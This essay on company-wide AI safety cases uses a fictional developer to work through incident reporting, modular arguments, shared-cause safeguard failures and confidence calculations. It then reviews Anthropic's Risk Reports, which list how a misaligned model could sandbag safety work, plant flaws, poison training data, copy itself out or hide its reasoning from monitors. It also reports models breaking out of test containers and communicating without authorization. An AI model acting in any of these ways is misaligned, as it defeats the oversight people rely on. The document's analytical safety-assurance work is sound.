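Suppose Calder and a competitor each run 10,000 tests. Calder's search would find 90% of incidents, and the competitor's would find 5%. Calder reports five incidents and the competitor reports none. The 95% upper limit on the incident rate is then about 0.12% for Calder and 0.6% for the competitor, so the competitor's rate could be five times the highest plausible rate for Calder. Most readers would still think the competitor safer because it reported no incidents.

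Anthropic's experience shows that disclosure can bring scrutiny that a company would avoid by never searching its transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Casar called Anthropic's earlier answers insufficient and asked for logs, a full timeline and the results of follow-up experiments. Most of these requests were reasonable. One question Anthropic had not answered was how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and any organizational case should include that number.

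Aviation reduces this penalty for individuals. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Calder could make a similar promise to its engineers, so that the one who connected the email account would have less reason to keep quiet.

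The scheme would work less well for whole companies. There are so few frontier developers that removing a name would hardly hide which one had reported. If the protection were too generous, a company could also neglect its safeguards and escape the consequences by confessing promptly. Voluntary reports also do not show how often mistakes happen, even in aviation, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report.

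A legal duty to report incidents would make it riskier for companies to stay silent. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies they must disclose and fix security incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this demand to the visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, which would be closer to the aviation approach.

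Such a duty covers only what a company notices and recognizes as an incident. According to Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that don't look like ordinary security incidents. Under a vague rule, two companies could see the same behavior and only one of them report it.

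A duty to report can discourage searching, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. Regulators could therefore require companies to search and to publish how many runs they searched, how they searched them and what share of planted incidents they caught. In July and September, Anthropic disclosed how many runs it had searched and described its method. Its October report, as Rijo points out, gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for the behavior it describes.

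## Combining the parts and stating how sure one is

When an incident undermines one claim, Calder has to work out what else in its case depends on that claim. If the case is a single document with hundreds of claims, Calder might have to reread all of them. Engineers reduce this work by dividing a large safety case into modules, each with its own argument and evidence, and recording how the modules depend on one another.

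### Guarantees and assumptions

In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly discusses why engineers split safety cases into parts and borrows ideas from software design to fit the parts together. The need to split them became pressing with aircraft that had shared onboard computers, which could run many combinations of programs. A separate safety case for every combination would have cost too much.

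For each module, the author lists guarantees, which are claims that other modules may rely on, and assumptions, which are the conditions those guarantees need. Calder might have these three modules:

| Module | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Copying the research model's weights takes at least 12 hours | Staff respond to an alarm within 12 hours |
| Monitoring | Staff respond to every alarm within 24 hours | There are at most 50 alarms a day |
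| Model testing | The research model cannot leave its environment without setting off an alarm | The monitors receive a log of everything the model does |

To join the modules, someone looks for a guarantee that meets each assumption and records the match in what engineers call a contract. Here the weight security module assumes a response within 12 hours, but the monitoring module guarantees one only within 24. A thief could finish copying the weights 12 hours before anyone responds, even though the evidence in both modules is sound. Calder could slow its outgoing traffic until copying takes more than a day, or pay for more staff at night. No module guarantees the limit of 50 alarms a day either, so unless Calder finds support for that limit, it becomes an unsupported assumption of the whole case.

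Contracts also reduce the work after a change. If Calder replaces its monitoring software and can still support the same guarantees, it doesn't have to reassess the modules that rely on them.

Engineers can sometimes require less of one module by claiming more for another, as they did when licensing the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The plant's safety case originally required a software-based protection system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A review then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup system. Weakening a requirement after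 the evidence falls short looks suspicious, but the overall safety system still had to be reliable enough for the plant, and later testing supported the new figure with high confidence.

### How sound modules fail together

A contract can appear to match when two authors mean different things by the same words. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and the software it connected to expected metric ones. Calder could make a similar mistake with its misuse filter. Suppose the filter's module guarantees a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 per message, but another module requires the same rate per attacker. If misses are independent, an attacker who sends 50 dangerous messages gets at least one past the filter about 5% of the time, which is about 50 times the rate the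 other module allows.

Two modules can also rely on the same limited resource. Calder's reviewers might be able to handle 60 alarms a day. The flagship's module assumes they will handle up to 40, and so does the research model's. Each assumption is true on its own, but on a day when each model produces 40 alarms, 20 go unread.

Other failures come from interactions that nobody wrote down. Suppose the security team blocks outgoing traffic from the research model's servers, while the monitoring software runs elsewhere. The block works as intended, but it also stops the logs from reaching the monitoring software. The software then raises no alarms, so nothing appears to be wrong. A contract check would catch this only if the person applying the block had looked up which modules needed those logs.

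Bloomfield and Rushby, in their work on AI and dependability, trace many such failures, in which every part works correctly, to engineers drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Their examples range from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to the 2008 banking collapse. This supports Feakins and colleagues' objection to splitting a safety case into pieces. Calder can partly answer the objection with exercises that cross the modules' boundaries, such as its staged thefts. Such an exercise would have revealed the missing logs even if no one had thought of them.

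### Adding risk across surfaces

Even if the modules fit together, Calder still has to combine their numbers. Suppose it also limits the risk of cyberattacks that cause at least $100 million of damage, which are more likely than the catastrophes in its top claim. It estimates the chance per year that each surface leads to such an attack as 0.1% for the flagship, 0.5% for the research model and 0.2% for the pharma variant. If the three risks are independent:

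*chance of at least one attack = 1 − (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.998) = 0.798%*

Adding the three figures puts the company's risk at 0.8%, a close approximation when the risks are small. That is eight times the flagship's risk, so even a perfect estimate for the flagship alone would miss seven-eighths of the total. Averaging the figures would give about 0.27%, which is misleading because the public is exposed to all three surfaces at once.

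If the surfaces share causes, the chance of at least one attack is lower than the sum. It could be as low as 0.5%, the largest of the three figures, if attacks through the other surfaces happened only when the research model also led to one. But shared causes make several attacks at once more likely. Suppose Calder sells the pharma variant to ten companies, each with a 0.2% risk. If the risks are independent, there is about a 2% chance of at least one attack and almost no chance of ten. If all the risk comes from one flaw in the shared model, there is a 0.2% chance of attacks at all ten companies, and otherwise there are none. The expected number of attacks is the same in both cases, so Calder should report the chance of a simultaneous failure separately, as nuclear analysts now try to do for sites with several reactors.

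The sum also leaves out attacks that combine two surfaces, such as the flagship and the small published model. Calder needs to estimate these separately.

### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Shared causes do more damage when Calder relies on several safeguards to stop the same attack. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests and a monitor catches those that get through, and each fails 1 time in 100. As with two layers of security, they fail together only 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both:

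*chance that both fail = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108*

That is about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times as often. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures.

Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness would barely help. All three would fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Calder would gain more by halving the share of common failures to 5%, so that the original pair would fail together about 1 time in 1,700.

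An AI company has good reason to expect its safeguards to share weaknesses. Calder may have built both its filter and its monitor from the flagship model, so wording that gets past one may also get past the other. It can estimate the overlap by running the same attacks against both. If each misses 100 out of 10,000 attacks, about one attack should get past both when their failures are independent, and about 11 when there is a one-tenth overlap. Testing each safeguard on a different set of attacks would give the same two failure rates but would not measure the overlap. Even the joint test may underestimate how often both fail, since a determined attacker will search for attacks that defeat both.

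### Claims that must all be true

The figures so far measure risk, the chance that harm happens. Confidence is the chance that a claim is true, including a claim about risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster's predictions of a sunny day are wrong 1 time in 20, we can have 95% confidence in such a prediction.

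Suppose Calder's top claim depends on eight claims that must all be true, and Calder is 95% confident in each. If they are independent:

*confidence in all eight = 0.95⁸ = 66%*

If Calder doesn't know how the claims are related, it can add up the doubts. With 5% doubt about each of eight claims, the total is 40%, so confidence in the whole is at least 60%. This lower limit holds however the claims are related, as Barrett and colleagues' own derivation shows, although they write that this second method also assumes independence. Confidence also cannot exceed 95%, because all eight claims can't be more likely to be true together than any one of them is alone.

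To be 95% sure of the whole, Calder would have to be about 99.4% sure of each claim. Barrett and colleagues found much the same when they applied both methods to a fragment of a safety case about AI and hacking. The fragment is meant to show that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to switch off the model. Only seven parts of the fragment need a probability, but each must be about 99.3% certain for the whole to reach 95%. With illustrative figures between 60% and 90% for the evidence, multiplying gave about 20% confidence, and adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero.

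Under these methods, every claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so a case that states all its assumptions can score lower than one that leaves some out. Calder could raise its 66% to 70% by deleting one of its eight claims and leaving that assumption unstated. A reader comparing two such figures should therefore first check whether both arguments are divided equally finely.

Confidence of 66% leaves a 34% chance that Calder's argument is wrong, which is not the same as a 34% chance of catastrophe. If one claim is false, the risk might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or it might rise a hundredfold. To work out the overall risk, Calder has to estimate how high the risk would be if its argument were wrong.

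### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a calculation of a very small risk gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk has to include the possibility that it isn't:

*overall risk = (chance the case is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if unsound)*

Suppose Calder's case supports an annual risk of 0.01%, the ceiling in its top claim. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the case is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1%:

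*overall risk = (0.95 × 0.01%) + (0.05 × 1%) = about 0.06%*

This is six times the ceiling, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the case is unsound. If Calder improved its safeguards until the case supported a risk ten times smaller, with the other figures unchanged, the overall risk would fall only to about 0.05%. Reducing the chance of an unsound case from 5% to 1% would bring it down to about 0.02%. Past a certain point, then, Calder should spend additional money on finding mistakes in the case rather than on improving its safeguards.

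Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk, but when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can be far above it and only slightly below it.

Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often careful work is wrong. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Retractions catch only serious errors that someone notices, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Neither figure applies directly to a safety case, but a company-wide case would be longer than most papers and would use methods that nobody has tried before, so a 5% chance of a serious flaw does not seem pessimistic.

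Calder can look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation, the three levels the paper distinguishes. The theory might be wrong if catastrophes can happen by a route other than misuse, theft or unintended behavior. The model might be wrong if hired testers don't behave enough like real attackers. The calculation might be wrong if someone enters a monthly figure as an annual one. If Calder is 98% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, it is about 95% sure that all three are right.

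A second argument that relies on different evidence would reduce the doubt, because Calder would be left with no support only if both arguments were unsound. For example, Calder might argue both that its filters stop attackers and that its models don't help those who get through. The two arguments are less independent than they look if the same team wrote both and used the same tests.

### The most pessimistic assumption

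The least certain number in that calculation is the risk if the case is unsound. The 1% above is only an assumption. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out what follows if nobody is willing to estimate it. If *y* is the claimed limit on the chance of failure, and *x* is the doubt about whether that limit is right, then:

*highest possible chance of failure = x + y − xy*

The formula assumes that failure is certain whenever the claim is false. With 5% doubt about a 0.01% limit, it gives a failure probability of just over 5%, about 500 times the limit. To guarantee 0.01% this way, Calder could try to prove a stricter limit of 0.001%, but it would need to be 99.991% confident in that limit. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic to be useful on its own.

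The bound falls quickly as the system is used without failing. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. The bound on its probability of failure starts at about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, it falls to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that failed very often would almost certainly have failed by then. It can't fall below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also states how likely lower failure rates are, for instance by giving a probability that the system has no faults.

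Calder could use this method for a filter, as long as it tests the filter on requests like those it will face and notices every failure. The first condition is hard to meet because attackers choose their requests to get past the filter. The method doesn't work for the top claim, where one "use" is a whole year of the company's activity. Recording 50 successes would take 50 years, and Calder will have replaced its models many times by then.

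Calder's result is therefore 0.06% if it trusts the 1% assumption and 5% if it assumes the worst. In an honest case, Calder would publish both figures, along with any evidence that the risk would stay low even if the main argument failed.

### The dispute over numbers

Engineers disagree about whether to calculate confidence at all. The most detailed defense of doing so comes from work on Assurance 2.0, the stricter safety case method. But even there, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. It also considers whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim, whether challengers have found defeaters, and which doubts remain. The argument has to be sound before anyone assigns it a probability, and to count as sound, it must be strong enough that no credible new information should change the decision.

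The best-known criticism is by Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed twelve proposed methods, most of which came with a worked example but no empirical test. They tested a method by changing a few inputs in its own example and checking whether the answer still made sense, and they found counterexamples to nine of the twelve.

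*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) repeats several of the counterexamples. In one, a system is safe if engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Another concerns methods that average the confidence in each claim. With one claim at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

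Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the incomplete hazard list as unsound before calculating anything. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole. The first reply is convincing for a claim that is almost certainly false, but less helpful for one that is 70% likely to be true, since someone still has to decide whether that counts as sound. The second reply relies on authors lowering their confidence when they split a claim, which an author who wants a good result may not do.

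The 2025 report also gives up two methods that its authors used to recommend, multiplying confidences and adding doubts, except in special cases. Both tend to give very low results, whatever the argument. The replacement depends on how the claims are related. The example below has three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship between the claims | Method | Overall confidence |
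|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their connection is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, with later claims judged as if earlier ones were true | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| They cover the same ground | Take the highest | 90% |
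| Each independently supports the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The result for claims that build on one another assumes that confidence in the second claim rises to 89% if the first is true, and confidence in the third rises to 95% if the first two are true. The same three starting figures can therefore produce results from 55% to 99.7%. A company that wanted a higher figure could get one by describing its claims as independent support for a conclusion that actually depends on all of them.

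Averaging is the method most likely to mislead Calder, because Calder faces misuse, theft and unintended behavior all at once. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging when claims deal with separate hazards, and it works well for a system that faces exactly one of several conditions at a time, such as a wet or a dry road. If Calder averages its eight claims, each at 95%, the result is 95%, but the chance that all eight are true could be as low as 60%.

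The case for using numbers is that words can mislead people even more. Before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. The same report acknowledges that numbers can mislead too, since the managers who overrode the engineers' warnings about *Challenger* relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

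People who write safety cases mostly side with the skeptics. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). The interviewees most often used peer review, searches for defeaters and checklists, and they doubted whether quantitative methods could be trusted. But the researchers recruited them from their own contacts, and the popularity of peer review doesn't show that it works better. No one has checked either these methods or quantitative ones against what later happened to the systems.

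Barrett and colleagues try to make the inputs less subjective by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. In their version, language models play the experts. Anyone can repeat this procedure, unlike a private judgment. But models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, so their agreement could create false confidence. The researchers found quantification difficult, but thought that attempting it could still improve a safety case.

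On this evidence, Calder should not release a model because a formula gave 95%. The defenders don't recommend that either. They suggest probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for comparing options. Nobody should take the final figure literally, but Calder can still use the arithmetic to find out which claim matters most. If raising confidence in one claim from 80% to 95% changes the result far more than anything else, Calder knows to look for more evidence on that claim.

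### A profile that a board can use

Calder's board needs a summary of the full case that still shows where the doubts are, such as a risk profile with one row for each type of harm. In this fictional example, the risks are chances per 100,000 per year, and confidence is the chance that the risk is within its limit.

| Type of harm | Residual risk | Confidence | Weakest claim | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
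| Misuse (limit 4) | 0 to 20, best guess 5 | 40% | The small published model gives novices no serious help | People have modified the model since its release |
| Theft and tampering (limit 3) | No upper figure | None | The drug company protects its copy as well as Calder would | Nobody has estimated the risk from governments |
| Unintended behavior (limit 3) | 0 to 10, best guess 2 | 65% | The research model cannot act outside a monitored environment | The search for other unapproved connections is unfinished |
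| Anything the case missed | Unknown | None | The case covers every surface and route | Logs do not explain 600,000 chip-hours |

A director can see from this that theft needs attention first, even if unintended behavior has been in the news more recently. Because the theft row has no upper figure, the profile can't have a total, and Calder can't support its top claim. Filling the empty cell with a guess would produce a total but hide the most important finding.

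Each number also needs a note on where it came from. A 65% based on thousands of tests and a 65% that two managers informally agreed on look identical in a table, and multiplying them by other numbers doesn't reveal the difference.

Calder can rank the open defeaters as Barrett and colleagues suggest, by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to check. Checking the unexplained chip-hours might take an engineer two days and could reveal a model missing from the case, so it should come before a year-long laboratory study of novices.

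The profile should also list and count the doubts that Calder decides to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby separate doubts that are negligible even in large numbers from minor ones that can add up, so that ten might be tolerable but a hundred would not be. If each team at Calder accepts a few small doubts and nobody counts them across the company, the board could be accepting a large risk without knowing it.

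### Profile or grade

A single grade is easier to remember and compare, as the company indexes show, but it doesn't identify what needs fixing. If Calder's profile became a C, the board couldn't tell whether to send inspectors to the drug company or pay for a better trial. A competitor with excellent security and no knowledge of what its models can do might get the same C and need the opposite remedy.

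Grades can work when everyone knows what each grade requires. Software for commercial aircraft has an assurance level from A to E, which determines how much checking it needs. These levels work because each applies to one piece of software with a defined job. An AI company does many things, and there is no agreement on what a company graded C should have to do.

The board still needs a clear answer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that whoever evaluates a safety case finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. For Calder, it might read: "The top claim is unsupported, because nobody has estimated the risk of theft by governments and the inventory may be incomplete. Calder should withdraw the pharma variant until it can inspect the drug company's data center." The profile would go directly underneath,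 so that anyone who disagreed with the decision could find the row they dispute.

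## Anthropic's Risk Reports as a partial example

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a company-wide risk profile than system cards or safety frameworks do. They rate several kinds of catastrophic risk, argue for each rating and cover more than one model. Unlike the fictional Calder, they also provide a real case in which a company found a defeater and corrected its published verdict.

### From one threat to the whole company

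The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed only the threat that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

At the time, Anthropic's policy required a formal argument about misalignment once a model could automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that the judgment was becoming harder and more subjective. It had promised to write the argument anyway for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and did so in its *Sabotage Risk Report*.

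Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and extended the reports to the whole company. It described the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole". That edition covered sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two threats from chemical and biological weapons, one from known weapons and one from new ones. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered one new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

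The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again covers the whole company, as of July 15. The 186-page report also covers an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development overall.

### The rules behind the reports

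Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect a week before the August report's coverage date. In it, Anthropic set these rules for Risk Reports:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every public model, plus internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports |
| Timing | A report every three to six months, describing the company as of a date at most 30 days before publication |
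| Contents | The threats and why Anthropic chose them, evidence about the models, the safeguards and how well they work, changes since the last report, future plans, and whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company |
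| Redaction | Anthropic discloses each cut and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the cuts prevent readers from judging the conclusions, or if the trust requests it |

For each threat, Anthropic must assess absolute risk, which the policy defines as the risk left after safeguards. It has to compare itself with competitors only if it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk. In that case, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust have to approve the report. This is a sensible extra check, because any company can use the same comparison to excuse itself.

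The February report instead used "absolute risk" to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Readers comparing ratings over time therefore need to check what each one measures.

Anthropic says it asks for arguments instead of a fixed list of safeguards because it can't predict which tests and protections a future model will need, and because it found such lists too rigid. It acknowledges that people will disagree about what makes an argument strong, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide this for all leading developers. It calls outside review an experiment because no established organizations or procedures for it exist. It says the coverage date lets staff examine a fixed situation thoroughly without adding last-minute changes.

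Each Risk Report describes the situation as of its coverage date, so under these rules the latest report could be seven months out of date when the next one appears. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring separate analyses of much more capable or riskier models between reports. It also promises to keep its safeguards as described or report the differences, which makes each description a kind of validity condition. But it will generally report a difference only in the next Risk Report, so readers may rely on an outdated conclusion for months.

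### The argument about misalignment

The August report's most detailed argument concerns a model that has access to important systems and tampers with them, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. The model does deliberately poor work across safety research.
2. It undermines particular safety projects.
3. It leaves hidden flaws in code for a future misaligned model to use.
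4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of Anthropic and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorized copy running inside Anthropic.
7. It undermines research at another major AI developer.
8. It undermines decisions in a major government.

Anthropic then divides the total:

*total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk*

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and leads to harm by one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but leads to harm by some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately causes in a model.

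Covered risk has three parts. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behavior across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in circumstances that tests could miss. For each part:

*risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

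The eight main claims fit together roughly like this:

- **Top claim:** the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low.
  - **Claim 1:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. *Many of the other claims rely on this one.*
  - **Covered risk**
    - Known misalignment
      - **Claim 2:** the expected harm is low.
      - **Claim 5:** safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
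    - Unknown, pervasive misalignment
      - **Claim 3:** a severe form is very unlikely to exist.
      - **Claim 6:** if one does exist, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
    - Unknown, context-dependent misalignment
      - **Claim 4:** the expected harm is low.
      - **Claim 5** applies here too.
  - **Uncovered risk**
    - **Claim 7:** the analysis of threats is sufficient.
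  - **Engineered risk**
    - **Claim 8:** the risk is low.

The formula shows the purpose of each claim. Anthropic has seen misaligned behavior in its models, so it can't argue that known misalignment is improbable and must argue that the harm would be small or that safeguards would prevent it. But the claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied to calculate a risk.

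Claim 5 depends on monitoring. For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, the main argument is that a misaligned model would have to try many times, often where monitors could see it, and that Anthropic would detect at least one attempt and act. Automated monitors check much of the models' internal use after the fact, and staff review the most suspicious cases. Coverage was incomplete in August, and Anthropic has since extended it to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

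A critique by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem, given how long its models' break-ins during tests went undetected. However, those tests differed from ordinary internal use.

Claim 7 is also too weak for its role in the argument. Anthropic wrote both the list of pathways and the answers to them. As thezvi points out, good answers to eight dangers already identified are little evidence of how the company would handle one that nobody has identified. A fairer test would be to have outsiders propose new pathways and see whether the existing safeguards stop them.

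The August argument also excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code, from its definition of misalignment, whereas the February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. A model that breaks a safety test by accident could do as much damage as one that does so on purpose, so an organizational case would need to cover both accidental and deliberate failures.

### How much rests on Claim 1

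A model that can act covertly could deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. For example, it might plan something harmful without writing the plan in its visible reasoning. Anthropic bases Claim 1 on tests in which its models were poor at reasoning silently, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at hiding their actions and at choosing the right moment to misbehave.

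Claim 3 shows how other claims rely on this one. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments:

- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experience with models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training of the current models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The results of the alignment assessment make it "unlikely".

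The four arguments are not independent, though, because each assumes to some extent that misalignment would have left visible signs. If a model could hide such signs, all four would be in doubt.

A model with strong covert abilities would also get past monitors more easily, so two factors in the formula would rise together. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the resulting harm. The product is 0.1%. If the model turned out to have strong covert abilities, its clean test results would be weaker evidence of safety and monitors would catch less, so the two figures might rise to 5% and 80%. The product would then be 4%, or 40 times as high. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer should spend more time on Claim 1 than on any other.

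The first limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, and it accepts that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide them in the tests behind Claim 1. AISI found in December that later models have become harder to monitor, so Anthropic can't simply carry the claim over to its next report.

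### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain of those arguments and so raised the rating.

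Even without that doubt, the structure of Anthropic's own report seemed to require the higher rating. Thezvi notes that Claim 8 rates engineered risk alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic also doesn't define the ratings precisely, so the change could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

The practical effect of a new rating is also unclear. No rule requires Anthropic to do anything differently when a threat's rating rises from "very low" to "low". Under the policy, the heaviest requirements depend on what a model can do, and the extra rules about competitors apply when industry-wide risk is high.

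Claim 2 has become more doubtful since the report. Anthropic called the expected harm from known misalignment low before it finished *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concluded that the models' own behavior was partly at fault for the break-ins.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

The clearest failure in the August report concerns biological weapons. The February report had described several layers of protection against them. Real-time filters blocked dangerous requests to Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from the filters and reviewed some activity afterward for misuse the filters had missed. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

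On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training, none of these protections worked as described. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with models there while the filters were off.

| Protection described in February | On the contractor platforms |
|---|---|
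| Filters block dangerous requests in real time | A setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking |
| Anthropic vets people who are exempt from the filters | Outside vendors vetted them, and many could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about |
| Later review can find misuse | The same setting stopped the filters' warnings from reaching any reviewer |

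In safety case terms, the gap defeated the claim that anyone using a capable model faced either the filters or Anthropic's own vetting. It also showed that the inventory was incomplete. In February, Anthropic had considered all of its models, but it later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The inventory included the models the contractors were using but not the setting in which they used them. The report therefore had portfolio blindness, even though it was meant to cover the whole company.

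Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and every attempt on the public product went through those filters. A malicious contractor didn't need to defeat them, so even a perfect test of the public product would have missed the problem. The testers could have correctly shown that no known trick defeated the filters, and the risk from contractors would have remained.

If every request to a capable model should have a filter result, comparing the number of requests with the number of results might have exposed the gap. Over eleven months, the missing results would have averaged about 400,000 a day. This check works even if nobody remembers that the contractor platforms exist, as long as the company counts requests independently of the filters.

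### Looking for harm afterward

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that a person had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source | Conversations | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Contractors hired to provoke bad behavior | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered biology that could have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

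This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. If 30 conversations chosen at random from 378 are all harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Anthropic said that an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor, and that a job provoking bad behavior would have given them the opportunity. Such a person would therefore have been hardest to spot in the group that staff only sampled. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

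Anthropic revised its February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low", even though it had found no misuse. This is the right way to treat a near miss, because the February rating relied on protections that were not in place and was therefore wrong whether or not anyone had sent a dangerous request.

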